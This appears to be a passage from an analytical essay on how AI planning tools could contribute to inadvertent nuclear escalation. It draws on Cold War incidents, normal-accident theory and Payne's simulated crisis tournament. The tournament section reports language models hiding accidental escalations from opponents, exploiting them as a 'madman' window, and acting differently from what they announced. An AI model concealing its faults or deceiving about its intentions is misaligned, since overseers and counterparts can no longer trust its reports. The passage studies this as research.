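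An AI planner could contribute to inadvertent escalation without giving erratic advice. If officers asked for the quickest way to win an air campaign, a sensible list of targets might include radars that the adversary also needs for nuclear warning. An erratic recommendation would be more visibly extreme, but the adversary would have the same trouble working out what the resulting action meant.

### Schelling on fear and useful uncertainty

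The American strategist Thomas Schelling added two ideas with opposing implications, both in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One is the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but the homeowner may shoot because he fears the burglar will, and the burglar may shoot because he can guess what the homeowner is thinking.

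Such fear becomes dangerous when it makes striking first look better than waiting. Suppose a leader expects a loss of 100 if the adversary strikes first, 60 if his own side strikes first, and nothing if neither side strikes. If he puts the chance of an enemy attack at q, waiting has an expected loss of 100q, so striking first looks better once q exceeds 60%. If the adversary could retaliate almost as heavily after being hit, so that striking first would still bring a loss of 95, the threshold would rise to 95%. Missiles on hidden submarines make both sides safer in this sense, because they reduce the advantage of striking first.

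Each side's estimate depends on the other's. If one leader believes his adversary's estimate has risen to 50%, he has reason to raise his own, and the adversary can work this out too.

Schelling's other idea is the "threat that leaves something to chance". Because a leader can't convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war that would destroy his own country, he can instead take steps that create some risk of a war neither side fully controls, such as sending forces close to the adversary's. The adversary may then back down to end the risk. On this view, some unpredictability is useful, because the threat works only if there is a real chance of losing control.

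Later scholars have built on the idea. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* starts from the fact that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear attack on an opponent able to retaliate unless its own existence were at stake. It argues that nuclear powers stay at peace because any conventional war between them might escalate unintentionally. The 2023 essay *Just Like Yesterday* discusses four books by sceptics of the theory that nuclear weapons have made major war pointless, and finds support for a similar view in the sceptics' own work. It suggests that fear of inadvertent escalation still restrains nuclear powers, though it calls the discussion preliminary.

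One could argue on these grounds that an occasionally erratic AI planner would make adversaries more careful. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* offers some support, citing experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

But Schelling's threat works only if the adversary knows about the risk and can reduce it by backing down. An undiscovered fault in an AI planner meets neither condition. A fault cannot deter an adversary that has never heard of it, and it could appear while the adversary is making concessions. Even a publicly known fault would endanger its owner as much as anyone. A state might accept a risk like that for a few days to win a dispute over something vital, but that would be a poor reason to keep the fault permanently.

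### The submarine B-59

Two events on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, are good tests of these ideas. The Soviet Union had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and the US Navy was blockading the island. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, but the Americans did not know this. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if an American attack breached the hull.

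The US Navy wanted to force the submarines to the surface without fighting. On 24 October it issued a procedure for its ships to drop four or five harmless explosive charges as a signal to come up. The State Department sent the procedure to other governments, including the Soviet government, but the submarine captains later said the procedure had never reached them. An American destroyer captain who hunted B-59 acknowledged in 2002 that his signalling charges might have sounded very different to the men below.

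Those men were in poor condition to judge. The submarines were not built for the tropics, and a sailor's diary from the voyage describes equipment failures, extreme heat, a shortage of fresh water and crew members losing 30% to 40% of their weight.

On the evening of 27 October, B-59 surfaced with its batteries exhausted. In 2022 the National Security Archive published an English translation of the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was on board. He recalled aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, powerful searchlights, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire, and destroyers cutting across the bow. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and he could not understand what was happening.

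Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, gave the most detailed account of what came next in a 2012 interview. He said Savitsky thought the war had started, called for an urgent dive and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

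The evidence for the order is weaker than many popular accounts suggest. Ketov was not on B-59, and none of the others who described the order saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but in his 1997 talk he did not mention his own part in it, and he used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 left the incident out. Arkhipov did say that Savitsky could have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or past it.

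This incident closely fits the conditions for inadvertent escalation. The Americans were deliberately harassing the submarine but believed they were stopping short of an attack. Savitsky apparently believed they had attacked. The Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedo, so they could not take the risk of a nuclear reply into account. If he had fired it, they would probably have assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack. The launch might in fact have been unauthorised, since the hull had not been breached, but an American president who had just lost a naval group would have had no quick way to find that out.

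### The U-2 over Chukotka

A few hours before B-59 surfaced, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory. The National Security Archive (2008) reconstructed the flight using the journalist Michael Dobbs's research. Captain Charles Maultsby had left Alaska at 4 a.m. Washington time to collect air samples near the North Pole that would help the Americans study Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights interfered with his navigation by the stars, and around noon he entered Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula.

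Soviet fighters took off from two bases but could not shoot Maultsby down. The Americans sent up two F-102 interceptors, armed with nuclear warheads, to guide him home and meet the Soviet fighters. SAC could track the whole chase because American eavesdroppers were intercepting Soviet air defence messages. It could not tell him what it knew because the eavesdropping was secret. Navigators instead told him to turn left until he could see Orion's Belt off his right wingtip.

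Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, did not learn that the aircraft was missing until 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it had entered Soviet airspace. He telephoned President Kennedy four minutes later. Maultsby ran out of fuel, glided for nearly an hour and landed in Alaska at 2:25. McNamara then ordered back a second U-2 that had left on the same kind of mission.

Soviet officers knew that an American military aircraft had crossed the border at the height of a crisis, but not why. The next day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy agreeing to remove the missiles from Cuba. In the same letter, he asked whether the flight was a provocation (Khrushchev, 1962, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*). He said his forces could easily have mistaken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful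 step". The Americans had said publicly that they kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times.

Khrushchev also brought up earlier flights. Another U-2 had crossed the Soviet border near Sakhalin that August, and the Americans had blamed bad weather. He accepted that the weather had been bad but reasoned that it could not have brought an aircraft into Soviet airspace unless somebody had ordered flights nearby. He concluded that the Pentagon knew what it was doing. Earlier deliberate flights had made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

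Kennedy replied the same day, explaining that the aircraft was unarmed and sampling air, and that the pilot had made a serious navigational error (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). He expressed regret and promised precautions. The explanation was good because it was true, simple and consistent with what the Soviets had seen, a single aircraft that flew home. But it came after the flight was over and Khrushchev had decided to end the crisis, so nobody knows whether he would have believed it at one o'clock the previous afternoon.

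Maultsby crossed the border by accident, but the decisions to keep flying near the Soviet Union and to send up nuclear-armed fighters were deliberate. A clash between those fighters and the Soviet ones was probably the shortest route to a nuclear explosion. An immediate Soviet missile attack was less likely. *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) says that the early Soviet intercontinental missiles were few, could not stay at high readiness and probably had their warheads in storage. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons. Moscow had time to learn more about the aircraft, if only because it could not have launched quickly, whereas Savitsky had a nuclear weapon within reach and much less time.

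A HistoryNet article argues that the risk of war in October 1962 came more from stray events such as Maultsby's flight than from the confrontation between Kennedy and Khrushchev, because neither leader fully controlled his own forces. That may understate how much the confrontation mattered. In a quiet month, an off-course U-2 would have led to a diplomatic protest, as the Sakhalin flight did.

### Payne's tournament of simulated crises

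Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated crises that included accidents of this sort. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

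On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions, adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Payne scored each action, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions.

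The software simulated accidents by sometimes moving a model's action one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the chance of an accident was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The software notified the affected side that the escalation was an accident but showed the opponent only the action.

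Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, or 86%, and on 46 turns in all. Payne's prompts invited the affected models to consider telling their opponents, but none did. Some tried to exploit the mistake. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and called this a "madman" window. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression. The game's memory made this worse, because an action far above what a player had announced stayed on record as a major escalation for ten turns or more.

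Payne describes the opponents' reaction as an attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. That is partly fair, but assuming intent was often reasonable. Of Claude's actions scored above 500, 60% were more aggressive than it had announced. Even at the highest accident rate, 15%, accidents could explain only about a quarter of these. An opponent that always assumed the escalation was deliberate would have been right at least three times in four, but it would also have responded to accidents as if they were deliberate, with nuclear weapons involved.

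GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, scored at 950, which threatens a strategic strike without carrying it out. In the other it had chosen a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, scored at 725, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The software raised both to 1,000. Both choices were already extreme, but the accidents removed the limits GPT-5.2 had tried to set. Payne writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, although he explains in the main text that it did not, which shows how easily an observer can misreport an accident as a decision. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, which it did once.

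Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. A real leader who never made concessions would lack one of the main ways of ending a crisis. Khrushchev, for example, ended the Cuban missile crisis by agreeing to remove his missiles.

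The tournament also gave some evidence on whether unpredictability helps. Gemini's output described its unpredictability as a strategic asset, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It won a third of its games against the other models, the lowest rate of the three. Nuclear threats and attacks of all kinds led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn only 25% of the time. These results are some evidence against Schelling's argument that unpredictability can be useful, though it is hard for any threat to work against opponents that never make concessions.

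### Deadlines and the rules of the game

The scenario set no deadline in nine games and a deadline of 12 to 20 turns in 12. GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between the two groups. Its median peak score rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900 in the games with deadlines. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. In one game with a deadline, its written reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

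A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 was very restrained. Payne thinks its training created a high threshold for escalation that a deadline could overcome, though he says he can't prove this from outside the company.

The two sets of games differed in more than the deadline. In one scenario with a deadline, the prompt told each player that the enemy was about to launch, that the side striking first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. The instructions therefore included the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. Another scenario said that defeat would mean the end of the nation and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the rest of the scenario.

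The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Threats against cities had little effect on territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, after which they had their full effect. A player that watched the results could have learned that using nuclear weapons was advantageous. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion, from their own simulated border crisis, that a game's objectives drive much of the escalation.

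### Signalling, use and the 95% figure

Press reports of the tournament often gave the same figure, 95%, for both nuclear signalling and nuclear use. Signalling means threatening the enemy with nuclear weapons, for example by announcing that they are under consideration or by moving them forward. Nuclear use means exploding one against the enemy. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the figure to signalling in its headline, but later quoted Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported only that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

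Payne reports that both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games, and that at least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 20 of the 21. The results for each model show a clearer difference. The percentages below count both sides when a model played itself, so each model has 14 appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
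| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14%, both by accident |

Across all 42 appearances, a model signalled in 41 and crossed the tactical threshold in 32. The figures for nuclear use may be slightly high, because Payne's category covers every action scored at 450 or more, including two threats, scored at 850 and 950. He mentions three times when a player made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The models were still far more willing to use nuclear weapons than any government has been since 1945, but they usually struck military targets, and all-out war was rare.

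### What a game can show about an adviser

A fair objection is that how a model plays a leader tells us little about how it would advise one. A player's choice takes effect at once, while an adviser's recommendation goes to people who have other sources of information, fear nuclear war and can ignore the advice. A model may also behave differently when the situation is presented as a game with winners and losers. In addition, no human experts played Payne's version for comparison.

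Payne partly agrees. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios, but added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. A model could influence a leader simply by leaving concessions off the list of options.

His main argument for the method is that models can play thousands of games, far more than human experts could, which lets researchers test theories about deterrence and escalation for which history provides few cases. He says researchers must first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't. He also says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. He expected newer models to replace these three soon, and they since have.

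The rates of nuclear use are therefore weak evidence of how often a current AI planner would recommend a strike. The finding about accidents is more relevant because it depends less on the exact models. The opponents saw an action but did not know that a fault had caused it. Savitsky and Khrushchev were in much the same position in 1962, and both considered hostile explanations first.

### When people follow part of a recommendation

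An erratic recommendation can have consequences even if nobody accepts it in full. Suppose an AI planner wrongly advises an immediate nuclear strike. The officers reject the strike but worry that the system may have detected something. They choose what they consider a cautious compromise and send bombers to other airfields, move mobile missiles out of their bases and raise the alert level.

The adversary sees the bombers and missiles move, but not the recommendation, the argument about it or the decision to reject it. The movements look deliberate because people ordered them and many units carried them out together. Although the sequence began with a malfunction, the result would be inadvertent escalation, because the officers meant to protect their forces and did not expect the adversary to interpret the movements as preparations for an attack.

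How alarming the dispersal looks depends heavily on what the adversary already believes. Suppose its leader puts the chance of an attack at 10%, and thinks that a country preparing to attack would disperse its forces 80% of the time and any other country 5% of the time. After he sees the dispersal, his estimate rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. In the earlier example of reciprocal fear, that is just enough to make striking first look better than waiting. If he had begun at 0.1%, as he might in a quiet year, his estimate would rise only to about 1.6%. If he had begun at 10% but knew that his opponent often dispersed its forces as a precaution, say 40% of the time when it had no plan to attack, his estimate would rise only to 18%.

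These numbers are invented, but they show why the same compromise could be harmless in one month and very dangerous in another. They also leave out the adversary's reply. If the adversary disperses its forces, the AI planner receives new and accurate data showing that the enemy is preparing for war. A second recommendation to strike would be less obviously erratic. Run-to-run variation might have exposed the original mistake, but it would be less likely to expose a second one, because the new evidence could lead every run to the same recommendation.

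Explaining the mistake would be difficult. Kennedy could describe a lost pilot in a few sentences. A government in this situation would have to say that its AI system had given bad advice, that officers had rejected most of it, and that the missiles now leaving their bases were a precaution. A government that was really planning an attack might say something similar. Officials would also be reluctant to reveal a weakness in their command system during a crisis. The models in Payne's games similarly did not disclose their accidents.

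Precautions can also make a crisis safer, because forces that an enemy can't easily destroy are under less pressure to fire early. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* accepts that efforts to make nuclear forces more survivable might reduce nuclear risks on balance, but warns that rivals tend to interpret these efforts "in the worst possible light". The warning is about competition between nuclear powers more broadly, but the problem would probably be worse with only minutes or hours to decide. The adversary can also choose not to respond in kind, as Leonard Perroots did during Able Archer 83.

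## Tight coupling: how one fault spreads through alert forces

A needless dispersal of bombers might only waste fuel, or it might set off reactions in other commands and then in the adversary's forces. The outcome depends largely on how quickly each part of the system reacts to the others. The best-known theory on the subject comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

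### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts hazardous systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one step triggers the next quickly, with little slack to notice and correct a fault.

A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. If a gate fails, the water comes through at once, but engineers know where it will go. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a change to one course may have odd effects on others, but the staff usually have weeks to sort them out. Perrow worried about systems with both properties, such as nuclear power plants, where small faults can combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators understand them. He called the results "normal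 accidents" because he thought they were built into the system, however rare they may be.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on technological disasters to AI, stresses that accidents can occur even when every component works. An early example in nuclear warning came in October 1960, when a radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon and NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. The radar had detected a real object, but according to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act.

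Perrow's claim that serious accidents are inevitable in such systems is hard to test because it includes no time frame, so forty years without an accident would not refute it.

### High-reliability theory

La Porte and Consolini took a more hopeful view in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991). They asked why some organisations that run very dangerous technology fail far less often than theory would predict, and drew on fieldwork in US air traffic control, on Navy aircraft carriers and at a California power company. Such organisations build in backups, learn from their mistakes, and use training and discipline to create a "culture of reliability". Supporters of high reliability theory think that a well-run organisation can make up for its members' weaknesses. They do not assume that people are perfectly rational, as the political scientist Scott Sagan points out in a passage quoted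 in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) objects that these organisations are not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights. If such systems are safe because they have slack, their record supports Perrow. The paper adds that war changes a crew's priorities, and cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake under combat conditions.

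Like a peacetime aircraft carrier, a warning centre on a quiet night has some slack, because its officers usually have time to make another telephone call. They have less slack during a crisis, so a good peacetime record is only limited evidence of how they would perform in one.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan (1993) tested both theories on US nuclear forces. Nuclear weapons were a difficult case for Perrow because they seemed to combine extreme danger with an excellent safety record. Sagan looked for incidents that the official histories had missed, particularly during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

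One near miss began around midnight on 25 October at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota. A guard saw a figure climbing the fence, later found to be a bear, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun. Pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles and started their engines. They knew there would be no practice drills at that level of alert, which ruled out the most likely innocent explanation. One of the pilots, Dan Barry, later recalled almost expecting to see incoming missiles, according to Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021). A commander telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop the aircraft.

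A guard's mistake in one state had nearly launched nuclear-armed aircraft in another. The bases were linked deliberately, and for a sensible reason, because saboteurs might attack several at once. The wiring fault was harmless until somebody used the link. Sagan told Racket that many steps would still have separated a take-off from all-out nuclear war. The interceptors carried weapons for destroying bombers in the air, so the more immediate danger was a nuclear explosion over North America, perhaps from a weapon fired at a friendly aircraft.

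Sagan's other main case was three radars that the Air Force hurriedly turned towards Cuba because its missile warning radars all faced north. They were at Moorestown in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama. Time's *The Buildup for Cuba* reported that they would have given about five minutes' warning for the mid-Atlantic coast and about 15 for most SAC bases.

This was a useful test because the two theories predicted different levels of reliability for the radars. The official after-action reports supported high-reliability theory, since they mentioned no serious false warnings and recommended setting up the same system in any future crisis. Sagan then read the radar sites' log books and interviewed people who had worked there. He found at least three false warnings, as the passages in Kelly's *The Role of the Morristown NJ Radar Station* (2012) show.

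On 26 October, Moorestown's operators were shocked to see a missile on their screens. It was an American Titan II on a test flight from Florida, and nobody had told them about the launch. They took a few minutes to determine that it was heading away from the United States.

Two days later, just before 9 a.m., Moorestown reported that a missile from Cuba would hit the Tampa area at 9:02. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* explains that a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba had been running when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused the operators. The office that normally warned them of satellites had taken on other work because of the crisis, and the overlapping radars were not operating. NORAD alerted its whole command but learned the warning was false when nothing exploded at 9:02.

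The tape and the satellite were each harmless on their own, so this is a good example of interactive complexity. The next step was less tightly coupled, because NORAD could wait for the impact time to pass without losing the ability to retaliate. A leader who wants to launch under attack could not use that check.

### How well Perrow's theory survived

None of these incidents led to a launch, which high-reliability theorists can fairly cite as evidence for their view. Borning, who was worried about computers in nuclear command, still thought the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to take missiles off high alert, acknowledges that in most past incidents only one or two things went wrong, whereas an accidental launch would require several.

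Sagan conceded part of the point, writing that the military had managed its nuclear forces with less success than people knew but "more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in Milan 2016, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

He used the theories to decide where to search in the archives, and he looked for problems that occurred during the most dangerous two weeks of the Cold War. This method is good for finding hidden faults, but it can't show how common they were.

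A false alarm that somebody stops is consistent with both theories. How the organisation responds afterwards is a better test, because high-reliability theory depends on learning. The evidence of learning is mixed. After the Titan scare, an Air Force colonel flew to Florida to arrange advance notice of launches, and test launches apparently caused no more alarms at the radars. Sagan called this rapid organisational learning.

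In his later chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, he wrote that little was learned from several other incidents. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers had rigged their new Minuteman missiles so they could launch them without outside authority. When investigators came after the crisis, somebody altered the evidence to hide this from higher command. Seventeen years after the Moorestown tape, simulated attack data caused another false alarm at NORAD.

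Sagan thought politics inside organisations explained much of this. Leaders find it easier to blame an operator than to change a procedure, so operators have good reason to keep quiet. Waltz replied that nuclear states have every incentive to take good care of their weapons and that all of them had so far kept their weapons under control. The Malmstrom case is a good answer to his first point, because a group of officers weakened strict control despite the country's interest in it. It doesn't answer the second, since nobody launched the missiles.

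Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was right about the danger of complexity and tight coupling but too pessimistic about the remedy. He mainly considered adding backups, while they list other ways to make a system safer, such as removing hazards and separating parts that do not need to be connected. Engineers can also provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship could sink.

Sagan's evidence strongly supports the claim that faults kept occurring and that official reports missed or hid some of them, but it offers much weaker support for the claim that an accidental nuclear war was bound to happen eventually.

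### Why a backup can add risk

Backups help most when they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason, so a system with many backups can be little safer than a system with one.

On 24 November 1961 SAC headquarters lost contact with the Thule radar. An officer tried to telephone NORAD to ask why, but that line was dead too. Two unrelated breakdowns at the same moment seemed so unlikely that SAC ordered its entire alert force to prepare for take-off. The lines all depended on one switch in Colorado, which had failed. AT&T had wrongly assured the government that it had provided separate circuits. The officers' reasoning would have been sound if the lines had been separate, so their false belief that they had backups made the alarm worse.

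A B-52 bomber circling over Thule ended the alert by making contact with the radar station. SAC kept an aircraft there as an additional check, even though NORAD had its own sensors at Thule to detect a nuclear explosion. But the aircraft carried nuclear bombs, and in January 1968 a B-52 with four of them crashed near the base. If one had produced a nuclear explosion, SAC could have lost both the radar station and the aircraft while the explosion sensors reported a detonation. These would have looked like separate confirmations of a Soviet attack, creating a far more convincing false alarm than the one the bomber had ended. Sagan found that nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had imagined this possibility.

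Extra safeguards also change how people behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article on security at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, Sagan questions whether more guards always mean more security. Besides common-cause failures, he identified "social shirking", in which people take less care because they expect somebody else to catch a problem, and "overcompensation", in which they take bigger risks because they feel protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security force and found support for two of the three effects. The simulation is modest evidence because the force was imaginary, but it shows that the argument is internally consistent.

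An additional source can also make it unclear where a warning came from. On the evening of 28 October 1962, the Laredo radar, which had just started working, mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report had come from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct the mistake.

### When two alert forces react to each other

So far the faults have spread within one country. Borning argued that American and Soviet forces were so reactive to each other that it made sense to treat them as a single system, in which each side's alert could prompt the other's. After the June 1980 alarm, the Pentagon said it had seen no discernible rise in Soviet readiness. An assistant defense secretary said he was "going to duck that question" when a reporter asked about the danger of escalating responses.

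Suppose each side answers any rise in the other's readiness with a rise k times as large. If k is less than 1, an initial rise of one unit leads to a total rise of 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k). The total is two units when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the rises never die away, and readiness keeps increasing until somebody decides to stop or both forces are fully ready. The time between responses also matters, because leaders can telephone each other if each round takes six hours, but probably not if it takes ten minutes.

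Political tension is likely to raise k and shorten the rounds. Borning thought the combined system could cope with one error, or perhaps several, in calm times. In a crisis, he expected officers to be slower to blame a computer and the two forces to become more tightly coupled. As far as the public knew in 1987, nobody had tested the two systems while both were on high alert.

Routine activity can also send the other side a misleading signal. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. According to Sagan, nobody responsible had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret the launch if it knew about the warheads.

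Unrelated events can look like a pattern too. On 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, US commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The supposed jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack.

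### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets provide a well-known case of automated systems reacting to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described how high-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, before recovering most of the loss within minutes. Economists still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the fall.

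This resembles a nuclear crisis in that each program followed its own rules, and the harm came from the feedback loop between them. Two AI planners that each recommended matching the other side's movements could form a similar loop, even if neither gave erratic advice.

But the trading programs traded without human approval, while an AI planner would advise people who could refuse. The market could also be paused and its trades cancelled, whereas no authority can pause two rival armed forces or cancel a missile strike. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A falling price also attracts buyers, which helps to stop the fall, but a rising alert level does not set off a similar correction.

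### What AI planners could tighten

For now, AI planners would probably affect nuclear decisions indirectly. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is focusing its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis and other general tasks, and that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat". But nuclear commanders also need intelligence and conventional war plans, so a fault in either could still reach them.

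Faster staff work is the most obvious way to tighten coupling. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that automation can remove the time, visibility and opportunity that people need to deal with unexpected events. Borning similarly argued that when software fuses data from many sources, people have less time to check its output as the volume of data grows and deadlines shorten. A staff that cuts a four-hour planning task to ten minutes could spend the time saved questioning the plan. But that extra time disappears if commanders come to expect a plan every ten minutes, or if the adversary speeds up as well.

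Using one AI model in several offices creates a common cause of failure. In 2007 a software fault made eight F-22 fighters lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. Flying eight aircraft together normally protects well against one breaking down, but these all had the same software and crossed the same line. Similarly, an intelligence office, a planning staff and a commander's advisers might all reach the same wrong conclusion because they used the same model.

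If several offices ran the model separately, comparing their answers might expose a rare error but not a steady bias, which would appear in every office, as with the imagined AI warning of June 1980. Settings that make a model's answers repeatable would also make the offices' errors more alike when they submitted the same prompt.

Another danger arises when one system summarises another's output. Suppose a model reports that some missile units have left their bases, "possibly for an exercise". A second model shortens this to "missile units have left their bases", and a third drafts options for responding to an enemy deployment. Each step is defensible, but the most important qualification has been lost. If the third model's paper is then filed in the intelligence database, the first model may later retrieve it and treat it as new evidence. Summarising of this kind could have made the reports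 of November 1956 more alarming, because merging scattered reports into one picture may make coincidental events look coordinated.

Sagan's point about unreported mistakes also applies to AI recommendations. An officer who gets an absurd recommendation can run the model again, and if the next answer is sensible, he has little reason to report the first. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI must work together as a high-reliability organisation. That would be difficult if nobody recorded the bad answers, because the organisation would not know how often they occurred.

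### What could loosen it

AI could also add slack. If it detected preparations for an attack hours earlier, leaders would have more time to check the evidence and talk to the adversary. The benefit would depend on how they used that time, because they might instead put forces on alert earlier, in response to an attack that may never come.

Some of the old false alarms came from missing information that a modern system could easily provide. A program could have shown the Thule operators where the moon was, or alerted Moorestown that a satellite was about to appear, even with no staff to spare. Borning complained in 1987 that computers lacked common sense and would not detect when they had gone beyond their limits. Current language models can supply a great deal of information about moons, satellites and swans, so his point about common sense is much weaker now. His point about limits still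 applies to a model that gives a wildly wrong answer as fluently as a good one.

Giving each office a different model would reduce common causes of failure, though models trained on much of the same text might still make some of the same mistakes. Using different models would also make the whole system harder to understand. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes this as a general trade-off in Perrow's theory, in which decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, and centralising it does the reverse.

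Simpler measures may avoid much of that trade-off. Staff could keep AI-written papers out of the databases that other models search, attach the original reports to every summary, and require a fixed delay before an AI recommendation can change the readiness of any force. A delay would be reasonable for moving mobile missiles out of their bases over several hours, but much harder to justify for bomber crews on a runway who believed they had ten minutes to escape. This is one reason why taking American bombers off day-to-day alert in 1991 loosened the system more than any software improvement could have.

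## Human veto points: who can stop a bad recommendation

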